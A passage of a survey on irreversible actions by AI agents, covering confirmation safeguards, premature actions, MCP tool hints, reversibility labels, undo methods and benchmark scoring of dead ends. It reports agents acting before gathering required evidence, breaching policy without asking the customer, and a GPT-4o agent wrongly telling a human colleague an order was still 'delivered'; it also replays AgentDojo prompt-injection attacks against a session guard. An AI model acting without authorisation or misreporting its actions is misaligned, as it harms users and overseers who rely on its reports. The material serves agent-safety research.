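The paper's abstract swaps the two domains. Mutating mismatches had a statistically significant effect in all six rows. The effect of non-mutating mismatches was not significant in three rows: both GPT-5 rows and Qwen3-Thinking on Retail.

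An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has odds of success of 3 to 1. Based on the figures for Claude Sonnet 4 on Airline, one mutating mismatch would lower those odds to 0.12 to 1, a success rate of about 11%. One non-mutating mismatch would lower the success rate only to about 71%.

Some of this difference follows from how τ-bench scores a run. It compares the final database with the one the task required, so an extra cancellation leaves a mismatch but an extra search does not. The distance compares only the number of mutating actions, so an agent that cancels the wrong booking instead of the right one has a distance of zero even though it fails. The regression also doesn't distinguish changes the agent could have undone from permanent ones. It is good evidence that failures on τ-bench involve mutating actions, but it doesn't show how many of those failures were dead ends.

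The reference runs had faults too. In one airline task, the user had two flights on the same day and the agent was supposed to find out which one to cancel, but the reference run just cancelled one. Cuadron and colleagues removed this cancellation and similar premature actions in other tasks, and published the corrected benchmark as τ-bench Verified. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the corrected benchmark's airline tasks and 45.3% on the original ones. The regression uses the original τ-bench.

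### A check before each change

Their safeguard, also called SABER, focuses on the risky steps. A second model checks whether each proposed tool call is mutating. If it is, the model generates a plain-language description of the call, which the user must confirm. The safeguard also adds a short reminder of the relevant rules before such a call, and it replaces older parts of the conversation with summaries of whatever is relevant to the user's latest request. Reads need no confirmation. Mutating actions make up 14–18% of all steps, so the user has to respond about once every six turns.

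The next table shows success rates in percent, without and with the safeguard. SWE-bench Verified is a set of software bugs for the agent to fix. Cuadron and colleagues tested only Qwen3-Thinking on it because of the expense, and they could use only the reminders.

| Model | τ-bench Airline | τ-bench Retail | τ-bench Verified Airline | τ-bench Verified Retail | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
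| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3 → 63.3 | 64.3 → 71.6 | 58.5 → 78.2 | 66.9 → 77.7 | 42.6 → 45.1 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3 → 62.6 | 77.1 → 76.5 | 78.9 → 82.0 | 81.4 → 83.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 → 56.0 | 73.3 → 78.3 | 72.1 → 80.3 | 82.3 → 81.0 | – |

The safeguard helped in ten of the twelve comparisons on the two versions of τ-bench, and the declines in the other two were small. The abstract mentions both benchmarks in its analysis of mutating steps, but the regression covers only τ-bench. The evidence for software repair is the 2.5-point gain from reminders.

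Cuadron and colleagues also tested the parts separately with Qwen3-Thinking on the corrected airline tasks. Reminders alone raised success from 58.0% to 68.0%, confirmation alone raised it to 68.7%, and using both raised it to 78.7%. On the corrected retail tasks, either part alone reached about 81%, but the combination reached only 77.7%.

The benefit of confirmation depends on who answers. Here the user was another language model with instructions about what it wanted, whereas a busy person may approve a call without reading the description. After the user responds, the agent's next action runs without another question. This prevents endless rounds of confirmation but leaves a gap in the design, because a revised call can run unconfirmed.

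### Acting before the evidence is complete

On τ-bench, an extra lookup did agents little harm. But Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *From Evidence to Action* that agents often skip lookups they need. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases with invented records from six domains: customer service, engineering, law and finance, research assistance, smart homes, and healthcare.

Suppose a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge, C2. Before issuing the refund, the agent should establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible and how much it was. If the agent has only looked up another charge, C1, it has no evidence about C2, even if both were for $49.99. The refund might still be correct, in which case a final-state check would pass the run, but SafeActBench would fail it. For each case, the benchmark has a hidden list of facts the agent must establish, and a program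 checks whether the agent established all of them before acting.

The agent only judges a proposed action in 86 of the cases and has to investigate in the other 570. Of those 570, the right outcome is to do nothing in 175, to take exactly one action in 131, and to take several dependent actions in 264. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses.

In the single-action cases, agents could usually carry out the action correctly, but they often acted before they had all the required evidence. They did so in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs that attempted an action. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 38.8% to 50.4%, depending on the harness. When agents waited for all the evidence, the action succeeded in at least 93% of runs for nine of the ten model-harness combinations, and in 83% for the tenth.

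This is a strict standard. A single-action case requires more than six separate reads on average, and an agent that skips one of them counts as having acted too early. However, human reviewers who examined 300 actions disagreed with the program's verdicts on only five.

Agents also stopped too early. When the right outcome was to do nothing, 21.7% to 62.9% of runs ended without an action but also without the required investigation. These runs count as failures although they changed nothing, so the overall success rates, from 37.7% to 67.2%, don't measure how often agents do harm. Stopping early is more worrying in cases that require several actions. In 10–33% of runs in these cases, depending on the configuration, the agent took at least one action but didn't finish the workflow, which could leave a customer with a refund but no notification.

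Judging whether an action is allowed was not the main obstacle. Given all the evidence and a proposed action, GLM-5.2 in its own harness judged 99 of 100 single-action cases correctly, but it succeeded in only 33 of the same cases when it had to investigate and act by itself. Every proposed action in that comparison was permissible, so a model that always approved would have scored 100, but GLM-5.2 also rejected all 24 faulty actions in a separate check. The gap shrank to 13 points in a second comparison, where Lin and colleagues balanced the cases to approve and reject and supplied the proposed action in both settings. That version scored only the final decision, so an agent could do well without gathering every required fact.

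Lin and colleagues also tested what happens when decisive evidence is missing, by making one necessary record unavailable in 43 single-action cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash each still acted in 23 of the cases, and GLM-5.2 in 20. Removing the record lowered the rate of action by 37 to 45 percentage points compared with the original cases. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the record, though some of those calls may have concerned other records or come after the action. In a subset of 22 cases, when a record was available and contradicted the action, the drop was larger, at 55 to 70 points.

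They then varied what the agents read while the record stayed unavailable. The table shows how many of the 43 cases each agent acted in.

| What the agent received | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| The relevant tool responses, in one package | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| The requester's assurance that the record was fine | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |

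The assurance discouraged the agents, though it might have been expected to encourage them. Lin and colleagues conclude that the requester's claim affected the agents more than the absence of evidence alone did. The package produced a statistically clear reduction only for Qwen3.8-Flash, and the warning produced none for any of the three models. The warning was general, whereas the reminders that helped in the SABER experiments restated the specific rules for the call the agent was about to make.

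## Can tools be labelled in advance by whether their effects can be undone?

SABER requests confirmation before every mutating action, including those the agent could easily undo. Users would have fewer questions to answer if the reversible ones were labelled in advance. But the partial tests by Canonaco and colleagues left many actions unclassified, so in practice somebody has to judge and label each tool.

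### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In this standard, a server offers tools, and a host, the application the user works in, forwards the model's calls to them. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints about behaviour to each tool. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, part of the protocol's Python library, defines them:

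| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, as opposed to only adding | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with outside systems, as a web search does | true |

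A tool without hints therefore counts as one that may destroy data and reach external systems. The hints are only the server's description of its tools. As Model Context Protocol (2026) points out in a blog post, a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files, so hosts must not rely on hints from servers they have no reason to trust.

Even accurate hints don't show whether an action can be undone. Sending an email only adds a message, so it isn't destructive in this sense, but nobody can take the email back. Overwriting a file is destructive, but the agent can easily undo it if it has a copy.

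In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined the hints on 98,291 tools from the protocol's official registry. About 74% of the tools had at least one hint, but 45% of all the tools came from a single publisher that fills in all four hints on every tool. Among tools from other publishers, 47.2% had no hints. The destructive hint is meaningful only if a tool is not read-only, and just 12.9% of all tools had a destructive hint that met this condition. There is no hint for marking an action as compensable.

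Few hosts use the hints. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the code of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits and found that only one, Codex CLI, uses the hints to decide when to ask the user. They also calculated what would happen if the 25 applications among them asked about every tool without a hint that it was read-only or non-destructive. When each application was paired with each destructive tool in the sample, the share of pairs in which nobody has to approve the call would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But the applications would also ask about tools that only looked destructive in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. Cautious defaults protect the user but cause many unnecessary questions, so a more precise label could be useful.

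### Five levels

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi propose such a label, Reversibility Classes, which has five levels. The examples in the table come from MCP servers for Git, which keeps the history of a software project, and SQLite, a small database system. In Git, a user first stages changes, which puts them in a queue, and then commits them to the project's history.

| Level | Criterion | Example | Suggested policy |
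|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | `git_diff_staged` shows the staged changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the prior state exactly | `git_commit` commits the staged changes | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | `create_table` adds a table to a database | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
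| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | `git_reset` takes changes out of the queue | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | `write_query` runs a command that changes a database | Never act without explicit authorisation |

R1, R2 and R4 correspond to reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. R3 also includes all changes to access rights, passwords and the availability of a service. Zhai and colleagues have a similar four-class scheme with no counterpart to R3.

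Exact restoration requires that a complete record of the prior state exists, that the agent already has the authority to write that state back, and that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. In the version of the file-move example that includes a recycle bin, deleting the only copy meets the first two conditions if the agent itself can restore the file. If only an administrator can restore it, the deletion fails the second condition and belongs in R3.

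The third condition matters because undoing an action doesn't undo other people's reactions to it. In an example by Trofimov and Novikov, a supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it, and the withdrawal doesn't reverse what the supplier did. Waghmare and Sufi therefore assign R4 to any call that is meant to deliver content to outsiders, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards. Incidental notifications don't count under their rules, though a stricter reviewer could reasonably disagree. If a tool changes a calendar entry and the calendar happens to email the participants, the level depends only on how well the agent can restore the entry.

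### Why the same tool can have several labels

A file-editing tool may write a change or, with a different argument, only show a preview, so one label can't describe both calls. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, each tool has a base level for its broadest effect, and the first matching rule in an ordered list can lower that level for particular arguments.

Each of these rules has to recognise a specific harmless form of the call. Checking that dangerous words are absent isn't enough. Nor is checking that a database command starts with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading data, because a SELECT command can also call a function that changes data. If no rule matches, the call keeps its base level.

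A call to an unknown tool gets the label R4, because wrongly guessing R0 could let the agent destroy something permanently, while answering an unnecessary question takes the user only a moment. The protocol's hints have cautious defaults for the same reason.

Whoever runs the agent can also lower a level by saving the prior state. An edit to a private file can count as R1 if the harness first confirms that it has a backup. If the backup fails, the original level applies. A backup can never lower the level of a disclosure.

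The program that applies these rules gave the expected level in all 738 checks. But Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected levels from the same rules, so the checks test only whether the program applies the rules correctly, not whether the rules are right.

### How reliable are the labels?

The registry, drafted with AI assistance, assigns reversibility levels to 536 tools on 20 servers. All its entries are still drafts. By these draft ratings, 115 of the 203 tools that change something (those not rated R0) can have an irreversible effect (R4).

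Waghmare and Sufi first compared the registry with the protocol's hints. They converted the hints to levels, assigning R0 to read-only tools, R4 to other tools that may reach outside systems, R3 to the remaining destructive tools, and R1 to the rest. They could compare 481 tools, and the levels differed for 118 (24.5%). The hints gave a higher level than the registry for 85 tools and a lower one for 33.

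In 81 of the 85 cases, the hints gave the tool an R4 label and the registry gave it a lower one. The conversion assigns R4 to every tool that isn't read-only and may reach outside systems, and the protocol assumes that both conditions hold when hints are missing. Errors in the other direction could be more dangerous. Ten tools had a read-only hint but an R4 label in the registry. If a harness requests approval for tools labelled R2 or higher, switching from the registry to the hints would remove the request for 20 tools and add one for 41.

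Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His rating matched the registry for 75, was higher for 67 and lower for six.

| Level in the registry | Tools | Share of registry | Rated in the review | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |

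The 51% match measures how often two AI-assisted judgements agree, not how accurate the registry is. Sufi is one of the registry's authors, and for 139 of the tools he approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI. Some of those proposals were wrong. One rated a browser search tool R0, although the tool can write its output to a file. The sample also includes every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, and disagreement was greatest at those levels. Weighting each level by its share of the registry would raise agreement to about 74%.

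The ratings mostly agreed at the two ends of the scale, but they agreed on only one of the 31 labels of R1, the lowest level for actions that change anything. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, and the R1 label depends on those assumptions.

### Would the labels stop the right actions?

A tool's risk can also depend on the agent's other tools and what it has already done. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a tool that searches emails, which can't be judged safe or dangerous without knowing which other tools the agent has. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore includes a session guard. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises the rating to R4 for any call that could send data to an outside destination the operator hasn't approved.

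Waghmare and Sufi applied this guard to 2,158 recorded runs by one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these they could identify the action responsible. They counted how many of the 29 actions each policy would have held for approval, and how often it would have interrupted the 1,209 harmless runs.

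| Policy | Attack actions held, of 29 | Approval requests in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every mutating action | 18 | 1,895 |
| Levels and session guard, web reads may disclose data | 29 | 1,904 |
| Levels and session guard, web reads are ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard held all 29 attack actions but made nine more approval requests than the simple rule for mutating actions. Its whole gain over that rule depends on how it treats web reads. A request for a web page goes to somebody else's server, and the address can contain private data, much like the search queries in MosaicLeaks. If web reads count as ordinary reads, the five-level guard holds no more attack actions than the simple rule and makes only four fewer approval requests in 1,209 runs.

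All 11 additional actions came from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. In its 21 harmless runs, approval requests rose from 34 to 47, so the guard could interrupt users more often in similar settings than the overall total suggests. The replay also didn't test whether users would have refused the attacks, or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### Undoing an edit after somebody else has worked on the file

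The definition of reversibility from planning assumes that nothing else happens between an action and its undo, which is rarely true of shared files. If an agent edits a report and a colleague then adds a paragraph, the user probably wants a version that has never existed, with the colleague's paragraph but without the agent's edit. *Baseline* (2025), which describes a system for versioning data, calls this selective undo, where the result should be what would have happened without the unwanted operation but with all the later ones. This can be difficult because later operations may depend on the one being undone.

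Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. The first restores a snapshot of the whole file, and the second does so only if nobody has changed the file since. The third is a three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one to remove only the agent's changes. Each result was the same for four variants of the file.

| Later change by somebody else | Restore the snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
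|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work lost | No undo, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | No undo, later work kept | No undo, later work kept |

Restoring the snapshot always brings back the original file exactly, so it removes the colleague's paragraph if the original didn't contain it. The merge works when the two edits are in separate places. If they overlap, a person has to decide what the line should now contain, because the program can't determine it.

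The same thing happened in SQLite. An agent created a table, somebody else added a row, and the agent's undo deleted both the table and the row. The database then matched its starting state, so a test that checked only for exact restoration would have counted the data loss as a success. A guard that checked for new rows first prevented the deletion.

In Git, the usual undo command moves the project's history back by one commit. If a contributor has committed something since the agent did, the command removes the contributor's commit from the history and leaves the agent's in place. In these tests, the contributor's file remained on disk, and a simple check again prevented the mistake.

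Saving the old value first can also make an R4 action recoverable. SQLite's `write_query` commits its change before it returns, so the database's rollback command cannot undo it. Waghmare and Sufi saved the old value beforehand and could write it back, even after somebody had edited a different row. Their reverse update ran only if the agent's value was still there, so it did nothing if somebody had since changed the same row.

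### An undo that fails in some states

If the agent creates an ordinary table in SQLite and then deletes it, the database returns to its original state. But if the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite also creates an internal table to keep count, and that table remains, empty, after the deletion. This is why `create_table` is labelled R2 instead of R1.

`git_commit` is labelled R1 because Git's soft reset command can undo a commit. After ordinary commits, the reset restored the history, the staged changes and the files. It did not fully undo a commit made during a merge of two branches. Git keeps marker files during a merge to record what it is merging, and the commit removes them. The reset restored everything except these markers, so Git no longer treated the merge as in progress. R1 is therefore correct for this undo only if no merge is pending. A harness could perhaps copy the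 markers before the commit, but the label would then depend on the harness doing so.

Such exceptions are easy to miss if an undo procedure is tested only in the state it was written for. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested undo procedures in many different states, for language models that modify their own harness. If a model sets a timeout to 60 seconds, for example, the harness must undo this by restoring the old value if there was one and deleting the setting if there wasn't. Of 600 modifications, 281 worked and passed the undo test, 197 worked but failed it, and 122 did not work.

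The browser experiments show that whether an effect can be undone can depend on details that a tool's name doesn't reveal. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and tried to get the text back.

| Where the draft was | Reopen the closed tab, Chromium or Firefox | Reopen the closed tab, Safari | Open the address again, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box | Recovered | Lost | Lost |
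| Plain text box with autosave in the browser | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Rich text editor without autosave | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The registry lists closing a tab as R3, and Sufi's review rated closing the browser R4. In these tests, the loss ranged from nothing to the whole draft, depending on the page, the browser and the method used to return to the page. The three browsers ran under different settings and test programs, so the differences between them may have other causes.

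Waghmare and Sufi chose all these cases to test particular labels, using small artificial files and databases. One failed undo is enough to refute an unconditional R1, but the experiments don't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary work. All the later edits were also made after the action had finished and before its undo began. Editing a file while the undo is running could cause further problems.

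### What a fixed label can promise

Fixed labels work best for tools that change nothing and tools whose effects can never be undone. A tool that can only list files does not alter them, and an email or payment cannot be taken back however carefully the agent prepares. For other tools, the label "reversible" holds only if someone has saved the right data, the agent is allowed to write it back, and nobody has since made other changes that depend on the one being undone.

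One response is to build tools that meet some of these conditions themselves. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once, each reversible tool has three parts. The first saves whatever the undo will need, the second performs the action and the third reverses it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves a copy of its structure and rows. The saved data lasts only until the agent's session commits its work, so the action must be undone before then. Tools for external mail and payments have no third part and are permanently labelled unrecoverable.

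*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a harness from Amazon, instead calculates the level of review from the kinds of effect a tool can have, so a tool's developer can't just declare it safe. It lets agents act without review if the harness can undo the action or if a permission limits the action's reach in advance. The second group includes some web requests that nobody can undo, so an action that needs no review isn't always reversible. *POLAR* (2026), covered in a later section, searches for a sequence of inverse actions when the agent proposes a call.

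A system that takes snapshots of the agent's whole workspace has less need for labels, but snapshots also miss some effects. Those in *AgentRewind* (2026) don't cover requests to outside services. If the workspace itself is a Git project, restoring one returns the files to their earlier state but doesn't undo the agent's changes to the commit history.

A correct R1 label means that the action can't lead into a dead end as long as the undo remains available. An R2 or R4 label doesn't show whether the action leads into one. Such an action may complete the task or ruin it, depending on the goal and the current state, and a label attached to the tool in advance includes neither.

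## How do benchmarks contain dead ends, and how do they score them?

A benchmark task, unlike a label on a tool, fixes the goal and the starting state, so its designer can in principle work out which actions make the goal unreachable. Several well-known benchmarks contain such actions, some by design and some because they simulate a shop or a mailbox realistically. (The section on looking ahead covers one more, SIMMER.) Benchmark scores rarely show how often agents take these actions, because a run that ends in a dead end usually gets the same zero as a run that stopped too early.

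### Gold and a laser

The simplest dead end is in Goldminer, the mining puzzle from an earlier section, where no action brings the gold back if the agent fires its laser at it.

Any agent that picks up the laser can make this mistake. The puzzle is part of AutoPlanBench. *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (Stein, Fišer and colleagues, 2023) describes the benchmark's program for translating planning tasks from PDDL into ordinary English. The model receives a description of what every action requires and changes, so it could work out the danger before its first move.

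The paper's results come from GPT-4o in October 2024 and are now out of date. The model either wrote a whole plan at once or chose one action at a time, with or without writing down its reasoning. In the step-by-step versions, a simulator reported what each action did or why it was impossible. An impossible action didn't end the run, but the model was limited to twice as many steps as a conventional planning program needed. The table shows how many tasks each method solved, averaged over five runs. It includes Rovers, another domain with dead ends, for comparison.

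| Method | Goldminer, of 20 | Rovers, of 20 | All 13 domains, of 260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Whole plan, with reasoning | 1 | 0 | 125 |
| One action at a time | 3 | 18 | 174 |
| One action at a time, with reasoning | 1 | 18 | 194 |
| Breadth-first search (no language model) | 20 | 20 | 258 |

The best Goldminer result with any prompt was 4 of 20, when the model read the original PDDL and chose one action at a time.

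Stein and colleagues count only solved tasks and don't sort the failures, so their results can't show whether the laser was to blame in Goldminer. Acting step by step helped a lot in Rovers and hardly at all in Goldminer. Early mistakes in Goldminer that couldn't be undone would explain this difference, since feedback is useful only to an agent that can still act on it. But the difference would also appear if the model wandered around the mine until its steps ran out. The Rovers result doesn't prove that GPT-4o was good at avoiding dead ends either, because the 20 small tasks may have contained few of them.

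### Deleted records in AppWorld

AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including Amazon, Gmail and Spotify. It has 457 API functions, a database of 370,000 rows and 750 tasks, according to *ProST* (2025). Hartmann and Koller give deleted database entries, such as past Amazon orders, as an example of its dead ends.

In one of AppWorld's task templates, the user liked the last garment of a certain colour that they bought on Amazon and wants to buy it again in the same size. If the agent deletes that order before reading it, it may lose the only record of what to buy.

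If the agent read the order first, it still knows what to buy and can place the new order, but the run fails because of how AppWorld scores it. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a set of tests compares the database before and after the run to check that the agent made all the expected changes and no unexpected ones. The tests accept any route to the right result, but a missing order is an unexpected change, so the run cannot pass unless the agent can recreate the record exactly.

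A test for collateral damage creates additional dead ends, because any unwanted change that the agent can't undo puts the goal out of reach. Suppose an agent is ordering a shirt and sends a stray email to the user's friend. The email doesn't matter if the goal is only that the shirt is on order, but the run is lost as soon as it is sent if the goal also requires that nothing else has changed. Many users would be more forgiving about the email, but they would also expect the agent to leave their old orders alone without being told.

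In 2026 an agent using GPT-5.5 completed 85.3% of the original AppWorld tasks that Chen and colleagues tested. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each containing variations on one template, and the agent completed every variation in 70.6% of the scenarios. Neither figure measures how many failures involved lost data.

AppWorld-UL changes the tasks so that the agent has to consult a simulated user. Some tasks begin in a dead end, such as a request to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist. No tool call can achieve this, but if the agent reports the problem, the user supplies the right address and the task becomes solvable. Agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in 61.8% of these infeasible tasks. In another group, the designers raised the price of an action or made it irreversible, and the agent had to get approval before taking it. Qwen 3.7 Max had the best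 result in that group, 67.7%. To succeed, an agent had to ask every required question and reach the right final state, so a low score doesn't mean that the agent did damage.

### One exchange per order

In the online shop in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent can reach a dead end while handling an ordinary customer request. The agent's policy includes the rule "Exchange or modify order tools can only be called once," so the agent must collect all the items to be changed into one list before it calls the tool.

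Changing the payment method on an order that hasn't shipped leaves the order "pending", and the agent can still work on it. Changing the items gives the order a special status, after which the agent can neither modify nor cancel it. An agent that needs to change both should therefore start with the payment method.

The same rule applies to delivered orders, as one of the benchmark's example runs shows. A customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. He says he has a couple of exchanges to make, but at first describes only the keyboard. The GPT-4o agent finds a suitable keyboard, gets his approval and calls the exchange tool for that item alone. When he then brings up the thermostat, the agent finds the right one and gets his approval, but the tool returns an error because the order no longer counts as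 delivered.

| What the agent does | Order status afterwards | Items being exchanged | Can the agent still reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | delivered | none | Yes |
| Exchanges both items in one call | exchange requested | keyboard, thermostat | Goal reached |
| Exchanges the keyboard alone | exchange requested | keyboard | No |

The policy is detailed enough to prove that the last row is a dead end. The agent can return or exchange only orders with the status "delivered", and modify or cancel only orders with the status "pending". No tool works on an order with the status "exchange requested". The one remaining tool that writes to the database changes the customer's default address, which doesn't help.

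The agent transferred the case to a human colleague, incorrectly saying that the order was still marked as delivered. A colleague in a real shop could probably have added the thermostat, but in the benchmark the transfer changes nothing in the database and the run scores zero.

Any agent that handles requests in the order the customer mentions them can get stuck this way. The customer won't prevent this, because he doesn't know the rule and approves the first exchange. An agent can also get stuck by picking the wrong product. In another run, the agent proposed the wrong desk lamp and the customer accepted it without checking, so the agent couldn't correct the order with a second exchange.

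Yao and colleagues examined 36 runs in which GPT-4o was at fault for the failure. Wrong arguments or information accounted for 55% of them, wrong decisions such as the split exchange for 25%, and completing only some of several requests for 19%. These categories don't separate dead ends from other failures. The first includes both an agent that forgot to give the customer a tracking number, which it could still have sent, and one that exchanged the wrong lamp and could not correct the mistake.

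GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the retail tasks in 2024. That was on the original benchmark, before Cuadron and colleagues removed some of its faults.

The airline half of τ-bench also has one-way steps. Its policy lets the agent add checked bags to a reservation but not remove them, and sell travel insurance only at the time of booking. If the agent forgets the insurance, it can cancel within 24 hours and book again, which most customers would accept. But τ-bench requires the database to be identical to the reference, and the database would probably then contain a cancelled reservation that the reference lacks, making the mistake a dead end for scoring even though it is compensable for the customer.

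### Games that can no longer be won

In many text adventures, players can use up or destroy something they will need much later to win. The game keeps accepting commands, and players may not notice for a long time that it has become unwinnable.

*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines 122 games from five existing suites and records which suites contain dead ends. It tests 34 models, with 100 commands per game. The table gives the average score of the best model in each suite, first without and then with extended reasoning.

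| Suite | Games | Average length of a walkthrough | Unwinnable states | Best average score, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 13.7 | Yes | 95.5 / 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33.1 | Yes | 81.6 / 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 5.8 | No | 75.0 / 83.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 41.7 | Yes | 82.3 / 80.1 |
| Jericho | 54 | 87.2 | Yes | 9.5 / 13.4 |

ALFWorld has the shortest tasks and no unwinnable states, yet the best models did worse there than in TextWorld. One reason is that its feedback doesn't explain why a command failed. ALFWorld also awards points only for a finished task, whereas the other suites reward partial progress. Jericho's games were written for people, and some take more than 500 steps. Even a perfect player would get only 57% of Jericho's points within 100 commands. So the table can't show how much the unwinnable states themselves lowered the scores of these models,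 which all date from 2025 or earlier.

ScienceWorld, a suite of school science experiments, lets the player restart at any time, so an agent that has made a task unsolvable can still complete it if it notices early enough. The limit is 100 commands and a typical walkthrough takes about 42, so the agent would usually need to restart within its first 58 commands or so.

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) go further in *TextQuests*, a benchmark of 25 adventures from the 1980s company Infocom. To copy how people play, they save the game after every command and let the agent return to any earlier point, since few human players would restart a 30-hour game after every fatal mistake. Like the reset action in Hoffmann and Nebel's proof, this option removes the dead ends from any winnable game, so only the 500-step limit can still put the ending out of reach. The agent must now notice that something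 has gone wrong and choose a saved game from before the mistake. Phan and colleagues report that models played notably better with this option.

A game's score is the highest share of checkpoints that the agent reached at any point. An agent that makes the game unwinnable after reaching 40% of the checkpoints therefore scores 40%, the same as an agent that has reached the same place and is still looking for the next clue. On average, GPT-5 reached 37.8% of the checkpoints without hints and 70.0% with the official hint booklets.

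An agent can be stuck without being in a dead end. In the game *Wishbringer*, most models had trouble getting back down a cliff they had climbed, though they only needed to reverse their own directions, which were in the session record.

### What each scoring method misses

Scores for the file move from the first section depend heavily on the scoring rule. The table compares five possible runs under three rules. A final-state check passes only runs that end in S2, the goal state. In S3, neither server has the file. A milestone score gives half a point once the file has been on the new server and another half once the old server no longer has it. An exact comparison accepts only the reference sequence, which is to copy the file and then delete the source.

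| Run | Ends in | Still solvable? | Final-state check | Milestones | Exact comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy, delete source | S2 | Solved | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| copy, delete copy, copy, delete source | S2 | Solved | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| copy | S1 | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| delete source | S3 | No | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| copy, delete copy, delete source | S3 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The final-state check scores the successes correctly, but it gives zero both to the agent that only has to delete the source to finish the move and to the agents that destroyed the file. Whoever runs the agent would want to treat these failures differently, because one more call completes the move, but a destroyed file can be recovered only if a backup exists.

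The milestones are worse here, although they look more informative. An agent that deletes the only copy gets as much credit as one that has safely made a second copy. The agent in the last row loses the file but still gets full marks, because it passed both milestones along the way. A better rule would award the second half point only if the new server still has the file. In a large environment, however, the designer would have to anticipate every such case. ScienceWorld's designers wrote the sub-goals for each task by hand. Hartmann and Koller mention benchmarks that measure how far the final state is from the goal. This measure has the same weakness if it ignores whether the agent can still reach the goal.

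A benchmark that consists only of recorded reference sequences can penalise a destructive choice but can't contain a dead end, because the agent's choices don't affect which page comes next. Mind2Web, for example, contains recorded sessions on websites, and its scoring program compares the agent's choices with the recording step by step. If the agent chooses "delete account" where the recording shows a different action, it loses the point for that step and continues from the next recorded page, where the account still exists.

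Final-state checks also miss what happens along the way. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can return an item without asking the customer, in breach of the policy, and still get full marks because the database is correct. AppWorld's tests for unexpected changes catch lasting damage, but a run passes only if it passes all of them. An agent that leaves behind a playlist it could have removed gets the same zero as one that deletes an order for good. (UndoBench, which a later section covers, keeps a record of an action's effects.)

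### What a second attempt is worth

Suppose two agents, A and B, each attempt the same task 100 times and succeed 60 times. A's 40 failures all leave the task solvable, while B's all reach dead ends. A final-state check gives both agents 60%.

Suppose each agent then retries its failed runs from the state it left behind, and a retry also succeeds 60% of the time if the task is still solvable. A completes another 24 runs and reaches 84. B stays at 60 because none of its failed tasks can still be solved. If the test program resets the environment before each retry, B also reaches 84.

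| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| After one attempt | 60 | 60 |
| After a second attempt from the state left behind | 84 | 60 |
| After a second attempt following a reset | 84 | 84 |

Most real agents will fall somewhere between the two. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, d the chance that it ends in a dead end, and u = 1 − p − d the chance that it leaves the task unfinished but solvable. If these chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, the probability of success within k attempts is

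- with resets: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
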